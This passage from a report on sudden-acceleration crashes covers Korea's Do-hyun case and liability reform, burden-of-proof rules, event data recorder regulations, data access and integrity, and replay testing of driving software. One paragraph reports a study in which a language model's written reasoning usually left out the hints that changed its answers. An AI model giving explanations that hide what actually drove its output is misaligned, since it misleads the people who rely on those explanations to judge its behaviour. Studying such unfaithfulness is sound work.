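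The Asia Business Daily's *Mismatch with Manufacturer's Shift Pattern* describes two other findings that the family relied on. The engine speed dropped from 5,900 to 4,500 rpm between four and five seconds before the final impact, which KG Mobility attributed to a gear change at full throttle. But the speeds predicted from the company's gear-change data matched the test car's speed in only one or two of about ten comparisons, and some were wrong by more than 50 km/h. This is a good reason to doubt the company's explanation, though it does not show which pedal, if any, the driver was pressing.

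The other finding is much weaker. The forensic service said that just before the first collision the car was in neutral, with the engine racing and the speed steady at 40 km/h. The test car was in drive and accelerated from 40 to 73 km/h. A car in neutral cannot accelerate under engine power, so the two results come from different conditions and are not the contradiction the family presented.

In May 2025 the court rejected the family's claim for 920 million won (roughly $650,000) and found that Choi had probably mistaken the accelerator for the brake. The Asia Business Daily's *First On-Site Driving Reenactment and Testimony from ECU Expert in Korea* reports that Do-hyun's father immediately announced an appeal, arguing that nobody could make that mistake for 30 seconds. The episodes in Schmidt's review lasted no more than 12 seconds, so this would be an unusually long error. But anyone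 who blames a software fault of that length must also explain why the brakes did not stop the car. No appeal judgment is known.

### South Korea's proposed reform

More than 50,000 people signed the family's petition to change the law. The family originally wanted the manufacturer to have to prove that the car had no defect. Ministries had discussed changing the law in 2023 but left it unchanged, citing the burden on carmakers, higher car prices and a lack of foreign precedents, according to Yeom. A bill in the previous National Assembly did not pass.

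A narrower version is now close to becoming law. According to 정 (2026), in *급발진 입증 부담 낮춘 '도현이법', 정무위 소위 통과...車·가전 등 모든 제조물 적용*, a National Assembly subcommittee approved it on 1 December 2026, with a full committee vote due two days later. Korean courts currently presume a defect if the claimant proves three facts:

1. The harm happened while the claimant was using the product normally.
2. The cause was within the manufacturer's effective control.
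3. The harm would not ordinarily happen without a defect.

The bill removes the second requirement, which a driver could meet only by taking the car apart or analysing its design documents. But surge claims tend to fail on the other two. The Asia Business Daily's *Sudden Acceleration Suspicions Occur Annually but Rarely Acknowledged* describes a case in which a Seoul court found a significant possibility that the crash could have happened without a defect, and was not persuaded that the driver had been using the car normally. A driver who floors the accelerator by mistake is not using the car normally, so a court that accepts EDR data showing this will reject the claim at the first step. Without new evidence, the amendment would probably not have changed the Gangneung judgment.

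Another part of the bill could produce that evidence by letting courts order a manufacturer to hand over documents needed to prove a defect, with confidentiality orders to protect trade secrets. If the company refused without good reason, the court could accept the claimant's allegation as true. These powers would apply only to lawsuits filed after the law takes effect, so Do-hyun's family could not use them in their existing case.

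### One crash under each rule

Suppose a driver is parking a new car when it surges into a wall and breaks her leg. She says her foot was on the brake. The log shows the accelerator at 100% and no braking, mechanics find nothing broken, and there is no video. The court cannot exclude a common-cause fault and puts the chance of a machine fault at one in three.

| Rule | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary US rule | She loses, because a defect is not more likely than not |
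| US malfunction doctrine | She loses, perhaps before trial, because she cannot exclude a pedal error |
| EU Directive, if the manufacturer discloses everything relevant | She loses if "likely" means more than 50% |
| EU Directive, if the manufacturer withholds the design of the pedal circuit | The court presumes a defect, and the manufacturer has to rebut it without its best evidence |
| Korean law now | She loses, because she has not proved normal use |
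| Korean law with the amendment | She probably loses, unless the manufacturer defies a document order |
| Manufacturer must disprove a defect, on the balance of probabilities | The manufacturer wins, because a pedal error is twice as likely as a fault |
| Manufacturer must disprove a defect to a high probability | She wins |

The last two rows show that fully reversing the burden of proof can matter less than its supporters and opponents expect. Where courts decide on the balance of probabilities, moving the burden changes the result only if the evidence is evenly balanced or absent. It changes far more results where courts require a high probability, as Korean courts do, because neither side can meet that standard in a doubtful case, so the side with the burden loses.

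The result also depends on who was hurt. If a court found that a defect and the driver's mistake had both caused the crash, the Directive would let it reduce the driver's compensation because of that mistake, but not an injured passenger's. In *Benavides*, Tesla owed compensation only for its own 33% share of the fault. Under the Directive's rule, it would have owed the victims their full losses of $129 million, though it could have tried to recover part of that from the driver.

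### Should the manufacturer bear the burden?

Yeom argues that the manufacturer should determine the cause of a crash because it knows the vehicle best. That knowledge is a good reason to make the manufacturer produce evidence, but a weaker one for letting it decide the cause. Manufacturers already investigate these crashes, and drivers often distrust the results. Shifting the burden of proof to the manufacturer would be more useful than another company letter because the manufacturer would have to convince a judge.

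A better argument for reversing the burden of proof is that it would give manufacturers a reason to record more. When the claimant bears the burden, missing data helps the manufacturer, and a company that fits a better recorder pays for it and may create evidence against itself. Under a reversed burden, the same company would want a record of what the driver's foot did, because without one it could lose to a driver who had pressed the wrong pedal.

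The EU's disclosure rule does less to encourage recording. It covers only evidence the defendant has, so a manufacturer that never recorded the raw sensor voltages has no record of them to disclose or withhold. The adverse inference for lost data has the same gap because it applies only to records that once existed. A claimant could still use the presumption for excessively difficult cases, but only after showing that a defect was likely.

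Carmakers can object to a full reversal of the burden of proof on the grounds that most surge claims are probably wrong, even if most of the drivers are honest. If 950 of every 1,000 drivers who report a surge pressed the wrong pedal, and no evidence separates them from the other 50, requiring drivers to prove a fault wrongly denies compensation to 50 people, while requiring carmakers to disprove one wrongly awards it to 950. Some drivers who would now admit a mistake might also deny it if doing so could get them compensation.

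As a rough estimate, if each of the 16,000 or so pedal-error crashes that NHTSA estimates for the US each year led to a payment of $100,000, the total would be $1.6 billion, or about $100 for each of the roughly 16 million new vehicles sold there annually. Serious injuries cost much more than $100,000, but many of these crashes injure nobody, and manufacturers with good records would defeat many of the claims. The extra cost would probably make cars slightly more expensive but not unaffordable. It would also give manufacturers a reason to fit a footwell camera if the camera cost less than the claims it prevented.

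A more serious difficulty is proving that no fault existed. NASA concluded that no reasonable amount of testing could show Toyota's software to be free of errors, and the same is true of any program of that size. If the law demanded such proof, manufacturers would lose every case. A fair rule would let the manufacturer win by proving a different cause, for example with video of the driver's foot on the accelerator. That burden would be reasonable for cars with such independent evidence, but harsh for older cars whose manufacturers could not have known they would need it.

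These arguments favour a conditional shift of the burden over a full one. If the burden moves only when a manufacturer withholds records or fails to keep those the law requires, a company can avoid the burden by keeping and disclosing them. It would not have to pay the 950 mistaken drivers merely because software is complicated. The EU and the Korean bill both shift the burden when a manufacturer withholds evidence, but neither expressly does so when it fails to record evidence. Korean ministries can also no longer say that there is no foreign precedent for helping claimants, although the EU's example does not support a complete reversal.

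### Why a driver facing prison needs a different rule

Suppose the surging car in the example had also killed a pedestrian and prosecutors had charged the driver. The one-in-three chance of a machine fault should be more than enough to acquit her. Criminal courts accept that some guilty drivers will go free because a wrong conviction imprisons an innocent person, while a wrong civil judgment leaves someone with a financial loss that insurance may cover.

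In October 2023 the police decided not to send Choi's case to prosecutors, citing a lack of evidence. The civil court later found that she had probably pressed the wrong pedal. Both decisions can be right, because a criminal case requires stronger proof than a civil one. In the civil case, the family's lawyer cited recent acquittals of other drivers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Grandmother Who Lost Grandchild in 'Sudden Acceleration Accident'*. Those verdicts may show that judges doubted the evidence, but they do not establish that any car was defective.

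Changing product liability law would do little for a driver on trial, because her opponent is the state. If a manufacturer refuses to disclose its code in a civil case, the court can presume a defect. In a criminal trial, the company is usually only a witness or a source of data, so it has no claim to lose, and a conviction may help it defend a later lawsuit. US prosecutors must give the defence favourable evidence that they or the police hold, but this duty does not cover source code that only the manufacturer has. The defence can ask for a subpoena, but federal courts generally require the request to specify relevant, admissible material, which is difficult for someone who has never seen the code. In England, the defendant also faces a presumption that computers work.

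Korean criminal courts have reached different conclusions about the same evidence. A trial court acquitted one driver over a fatal crash because it accepted that sudden acceleration was possible. In October 2024 an appeal court in Daejeon convicted him and gave him a suspended one-year sentence, as The Asia Business Daily's *"Sudden Acceleration Fatal Accident" First Trial Acquittal Overturned* reports. Judges can reasonably disagree about how much doubt remains, which is a reason not to rely on a pedal reading alone.

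Courts can still convict drivers under a demanding standard. In the Seoul City Hall case, the shoe mark, the video and the condition of the brakes all supported the EDR data. The appeal court had no doubt that the driver was at fault, and shortened the sentence only because it treated all the deaths and injuries as the result of a single act (*Supreme Court upholds 5 year prison term in Seoul City Hall Station*, 2025).

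## What records and access would let an outsider decide?

In the Seoul City Hall case, police could check the EDR against a shoe mark and street video, but they had those only by luck. A car could collect similar evidence after every crash if it recorded the right signals and someone other than the manufacturer could read them.

### What a car should record

Most existing records contain the pedal position after the software has processed it. To find where a false command began, an investigator needs readings from several points between the pedal and the wheels:

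| Record | What an investigator could check |
|---|---|
| Voltages from both pedal sensors, before any correction | Whether processing turned a released pedal into a pressed one |
| Pedal position after processing | What value the software used to calculate power |
| Torque requested and torque delivered | Whether the motor produced more than the software requested |
| Brake pedal travel and brake fluid pressure | How hard the driver braked and whether the brakes responded |
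| The system in control, with the time of each change | Whether the driver or the software was steering, accelerating and braking |
| Software version, fault codes, restarts and supply voltage | Which program to test and whether the electronics were working normally |

Belt's calibration theory shows why the uncorrected values matter. Suppose a converter measures the 1.65-volt reference as 0.33 volts while the driver's foot is off the accelerator. The log would show the pedal about 80% pressed, but the uncorrected readings would show both sensors at their resting values and the reference at a fifth of its proper value. Saving those three readings 100 times a second for a minute would take about 36 kilobytes, much less than a phone photograph.

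Uncorrected readings would not expose every fault. NASA found that two precise faults in Toyota's pedal sensors could produce believable voltages, and every later record would contain those voltages. So at least one record must come from equipment that shares no sensor, converter or software with the accelerator.

A camera pointed at the pedals is the simplest example. If it has its own memory and backup power, a fault in the accelerator circuit cannot make it show a foot that wasn't there. In the earlier example where half of all faults are common-cause, the odds of driver error were 190 to 1 given the log. Suppose examiners misjudge clear footage in one crash in 1,000. Video of a foot off the accelerator would then make a machine fault about five times as likely as driver error.

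South Korea has shown UN vehicle regulators pedal-camera footage from an electric taxi that hit a wall in Seoul in November 2023. The 65-year-old driver said the brakes had failed, but the footage showed him pressing the accelerator repeatedly and never touching the brake. The camera would also have cleared him if he had been right.

A pedal camera has limits too. It shows where the foot was but not why, so in the Katy case it might not distinguish a deliberate press from an unconscious one. Investigators also have to align its clock with the car's, for example by matching the jolt of the impact in both records, to tell whether the foot moved before or after the car surged. A switch under the accelerator, wired to a separate recorder, would be cheaper and would show when something pressed the pedal, but not whether it was a foot or a floor mat.

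### What the rules require

NHTSA decided in 2024 to lengthen the recordings that US cars must make, but its *Event Data Recorders* (2026) delayed the change. The international counterpart is UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/545* (2022) made compulsory in the EU. *UN R160* (2026), published by the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, summarises a draft revision.

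Separate rules cover recorders for automated driving, which log when the software was in control. These rules include UN regulations, a Chinese standard described in SESEC's *New Mandatory Standards for Vehicle Cybersecurity, Software Updates, and Automated Driving Data*, and Germany's road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), as amended up to May 2026.

| Rule | Required record | Status in December 2026 |
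|---|---|---|
| US Part 563, current version | If the car has an EDR: speed, accelerator, and brake on or off, twice a second for 5 seconds before a crash | In force |
| US Part 563, amended version | The same data ten times a second for 20 seconds | Applies to a quarter of each large maker's EDR-equipped cars from September 2028 and all of them from September 2031 |
| UN Regulation 160, as the EU applies it | The same data, plus steering, engine speed, stability control, cruise control and emergency braking, mostly twice a second for 5 seconds | Compulsory for new cars and vans in the EU since July 2024 |
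| Draft revision of UN Regulation 160 | Separate throttle and accelerator readings, at ten a second; status of driver assistance and pedal-error software | Not adopted |
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | Times when the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, or the driver overrode it | In force since 2021 |
| Draft UN Regulation 185, automated driving | A data storage system for safety-relevant data | Not in force |
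| China's GB 44497-2024 | A data storage system for automated driving | In force since January 2026 |
| German act, section 63a | Time and position when control changes hands, the system asks the driver to take over, or it has a fault | In force |
| German act, section 1g, driverless vehicles | 13 kinds of data, including speed, software version, supply voltage and outside commands | In force |

The longer US recording will contain about 200 readings of each signal instead of about ten. A quick pedal press can fall between readings, as NHTSA thought had happened in the 2010 Corolla. At ten readings a second, a press lasting three-tenths of a second would appear about three times. NHTSA gives pedal misapplication as one reason for the faster rate. But if the pedal sensor is wrong, the recorder will save more false readings.

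The EDR rules also don't require the data for some of the most useful comparisons. UNECE defines "engine throttle" as the acceleration the driver requests, measured at the accelerator, so a recorder can meet the rule without showing whether the engine responded as requested. The draft revision would separate the accelerator and engine readings, but the rules do not require a record of the torque an electric motor delivered. For the brake, they require only an on-or-off reading, which would not have shown whether Zhang Yazhou's father braked gently or his brakes lacked power assistance.

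Under UN Regulation 160, a car's event data recorder normally saves data only if the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds or a device such as an airbag deploys. If a car surges and the driver stops it in time, the recorder will probably save nothing. Yet such cases can be among the best evidence of a fault. Investigators understood the Boeing 737's rudder problem partly because the Eastwind crew survived it.

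The rules for automated driving have a different gap. They generally cover systems that take over the whole driving task, at least for a time, so most would not apply to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the system in the Katy crash. The draft revision of Regulation 160 would partly fill this gap by recording the status of driver-assistance systems. An August version of the draft on GlobalAutoRegs would let countries stop accepting new approvals under the older rules from September 2031.

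The new UN regulation on automated driving will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, because the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported in June that it should take effect in about a month. China's recorder standard is already in force, and TechNode reports that a mandatory safety standard for automated driving will follow in July 2027.

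A court can use a record of which system was in control to decide whose driving to examine. The record does not settle who was at fault, because an automated car can be driving correctly when somebody else hits it. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, goes too far in suggesting that such a record would establish that the manufacturer was legally liable instead of the person on board. TRL's other use for the data, comparing what the system did with how it should have performed, is closer to what a court needs.

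### Who may read the data

In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes EDR data the property of the car's owner or lessee. Others generally need the owner's consent or a court order to access it, with exceptions for federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and traffic research. Part 563 also requires manufacturers to make sure a tool for reading the EDR is on sale.

The Act covers only EDR data, which excludes audio and video. It gives an owner no right to the vehicle log or to a collision snapshot on the company's servers. Gupta, who repeatedly asked Tesla for her log, could not have used the Act to get it. A pedestrian hit by a car does not own the car's EDR and may have to sue to see its data.

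EU rules make the data in a car's event data recorder (EDR) easier to read but harder to connect to a particular crash. The European Commission requires manufacturers to make the data available through the car's standard diagnostic port, or directly from the recorder if a crash has broken the port. If an approval authority asks, manufacturers must also explain to toolmakers how to retrieve and interpret the data. But UN Regulation 160 does not cover the date, the location or the vehicle identification number, and the EU forbids the recorder from supplying data that would identify a person. An outsider therefore needs evidence of which car the recorder came from.

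The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives the user of a connected product, such as a car's owner or lessee, the right to get data that the manufacturer can readily obtain, free of charge and with the information needed to interpret it. This should include pedal positions recorded in the vehicle log. The user can also have the data sent to someone else, such as an independent engineer.

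The Data Act still leaves out much of the evidence in a software dispute. It does not cover source code, and it generally excludes conclusions the software derives from the data, such as a label identifying an object as a parked car. It also excludes readings the car was never designed to store or send outside the component that produced them, which could include the uncorrected pedal voltages. A manufacturer can refuse to share a trade secret in exceptional cases if it shows that serious economic damage is highly likely. The Act also gives an injured pedestrian no right to the data, because a pedestrian is not the car's user.

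German law requires a vehicle's keeper to arrange for injured third parties to receive the handover data if they need it to make or defend a claim after a crash. But this right is useful only if the data can be found and read. In *Fahrmodusspeicher für automatisierte Fahrfunktionen* (2019), the motoring association ADAC complained that the law did not specify where cars should store the data or how people entitled to it would access it. The current act still leaves the location and method of storage to further regulations.

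The retention period can also end before the deadline to sue. Section 63a requires deletion after six months, or three years if the car was in a crash. German claims usually expire three years after the end of the year in which the victim learns of them. After a crash in January 2027, the law could require deletion in January 2030, although the victim could sue until the end of that year.

### Protecting the data

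Before anyone powers up a damaged computer, an engineer should use read-only equipment to make a forensic copy of its memory, like the one made in *Benavides*. The copy proves what the chip contained when the engineer read it, but it cannot restore data the car had already overwritten, and it may be unreadable if the manufacturer encrypted the memory and keeps the key.

UN Regulation 160 provides a simple check on handling after a crash. The event data recorder saves the number of times the car has been powered up, once at the crash and again at the readout. If the count rose by more than the readout itself explains, someone powered up the car in between.

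A hash is a short code calculated from a file, like the checksum in *Benavides* but much harder to fake. If the car sends the hash to an independent timestamping service just after a crash, anyone with the file can later check whether anyone has altered it since. A matching hash does not show that the data was accurate when the car recorded it, because a file with a false accelerator reading of 88% also produces a valid hash.

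To detect missing entries as well, the recorder can link the hashes in a chain:

hash of this entry = H(hash of the previous entry, this entry),

where H is the calculation that produces the code. Removing or changing an entry breaks every later link. A company that holds the whole chain could recalculate it, so someone outside the company has to keep recent hashes. Those hashes would also prove that a record had existed. If the family's lawyers in *Benavides* had held one for the snapshot, Tesla could not have claimed that the car never created it.

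A neutral body could store the data as well as the hashes. When Germany was preparing its law on driverless vehicles, an expert statement to the Bundestag recommended that a neutral body receive the data and pass it on, without personal details, to those entitled to it. Lawmakers instead made the vehicle's keeper responsible for storage. Neutral storage protects against loss and selective release, much as official custody of flight recorders does, but the neutral body could not tell whether the manufacturer had sent everything. Comparing the stored files with a crash count kept in each car would reveal some gaps.

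Outsiders also need to check the tool that translates the data. If manufacturers published the data format, outsiders could read the same file with two independent tools and find errors like Tesla's reversed acceleration figures. Agreement between the tools would show that the data was translated correctly, but the sensor could still have recorded it incorrectly.

### Testing the software

US courts can order a company to disclose its source code under conditions that protect trade secrets. Typically, the other side's experts read the code on a computer with no internet connection, may print only limited extracts, and may not use what they learn for a competitor. The review of Toyota's code followed this pattern. The same approach can work in criminal cases. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a murder defendant's experts could examine the code of a DNA analysis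 program under a protective order.

A review of the source code can show that a fault is possible, but rarely that it happened in a particular crash. The experts also need to confirm that they have the right code. They can compile it into a program the car can run and compare the result with the program in the crashed car. This check may be impossible if the manufacturer did not keep both the exact version of the code and the tools used to build it.

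Replay testing checks a single crash more directly. Engineers feed the recorded inputs into the same software version, ideally on the same type of computer, and compare its commands with those in the log. If the commands match, the software probably responded as it normally would to those inputs. The engineers can then change one input, for example by setting the accelerator to zero, to see whether the software would have avoided the crash.

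The test depends on where in the system the inputs were recorded. If Belt's theory were right, replaying the uncorrected readings could reproduce the false pedal press. Replaying the processed value of 80% would only show that the car accelerates when the pedal is at 80%. A replay can also miss a fault in the computer itself. Corrupted memory might have stopped Toyota's Task X in one car, but the task would keep running on a healthy test computer. A mismatch between the replay and the log would therefore be a reason to examine the hardware.

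### When the driving software is learned

In conventional software, an expert can often find the lines of code that make a car brake. A neural network's behaviour depends instead on millions or billions of numbers that are adjusted as it trains on examples. Tesla said in early 2024 that a network trained on video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of its city-driving code. The remaining code runs the network, but reading it would not explain why the car steered towards a particular house.

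Some newer systems produce an explanation in words. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that writes out its reasoning as it plans a path. Extra training made the reasoning 37% more consistent with the planned path, which implies that the two did not always agree before.

A plausible explanation can also leave out what influenced the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning of the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time. The experiment did not involve driving, but it gives courts good reason to treat such an explanation as a clue to be tested.

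Replay is a better test because it examines what the software does. Engineers could make a parked car in the recorded scene easier to see, or remove a shadow, and see whether the network brakes. The results would show which features of the scene affected its behaviour, even if nobody could explain the calculation in words. But the engineers would need the original network, and a manufacturer that updates its software every few weeks may not keep every version unless the law requires it.

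An outsider would also need the camera images. A 2026 proposal for the UN rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require recorders to save images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. At 62 mph a car covers about 640 feet in seven seconds, so the images would have included the moment when, according to the plaintiffs in *Benavides*, the radar detected the SUV. The images would not show whether a driver had stopped watching the road a minute earlier.

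A network may not give the same output each time from the same input. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab gave a language model the same prompt 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness turned off, and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because the server processed the prompt in batches of different sizes, which changed the order of the arithmetic. With this corrected, all 1,000 answers matched. A car's computer does not process requests from many users at once, but differences in timing could have a similar effect. Manufacturers should therefore design the software for exact replay, or repeat each test many times and report how often the car brakes.

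### Privacy, trade secrets, security and cost

More detailed records can expose drivers as well as manufacturers. One commenter on the US rule told NHTSA that longer recordings needed clear limits on who could use them. A pedal camera would intrude less if it filmed only the footwell and overwrote the video unless the car crashed. Location data is more sensitive because a long history can show where someone lives, works and sleeps. The German rule limits this by saving the car's position only when control passes between the driver and the system, the system prompts the driver to take over, or a fault occurs.

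Pedal voltages and brake pressure reveal little about how a company designs its software, so trade secrets are a weak reason to withhold them. Trade secrets are a stronger reason to restrict access to source code and trained networks, but a confidential review or a replay at an independent laboratory would protect the code and networks.

Open access also creates a security risk. The engineers' association IEEE (2023) has published a recorder standard that includes a lock for the diagnostic port. An IEEE group told NHTSA that without a lock, someone could use the port to delete or copy crash data. NHTSA declined to adopt the standard because it was outside the scope of the rule. The owner would need to be able to open any such lock, because if only the manufacturer could, outsiders would still depend on the manufacturer for the data.

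Better records of the existing signals are cheap. NHTSA estimates that the longer recording will cost between $0.87 and $2.20 per EDR. Suppliers say it may also require more backup power, because the recorder has to finish saving after a crash cuts the electricity. Carmakers warned that they might switch off some EDRs if they had to comply by 2027. They could do this because US law does not require cars to have EDRs. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that the changes were minor and that more than 99% of new vehicles already had EDRs. The carmakers' warning is a good reason to make the recorder compulsory, as the EU has done.

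An independent record would cost more. If a pedal camera added $20 to each of the roughly 16 million new vehicles sold in the US every year, it would cost $320 million a year, or about $20,000 for each of the estimated 16,000 annual pedal-error crashes. That is hard to justify only to settle disputes, since many of those drivers admit the mistake. A separate pedal switch and recorder costing $2 would reduce that to about $2,000 per crash, which makes it a better candidate for a compulsory rule. Taxi companies and worried drivers could choose to add a camera.
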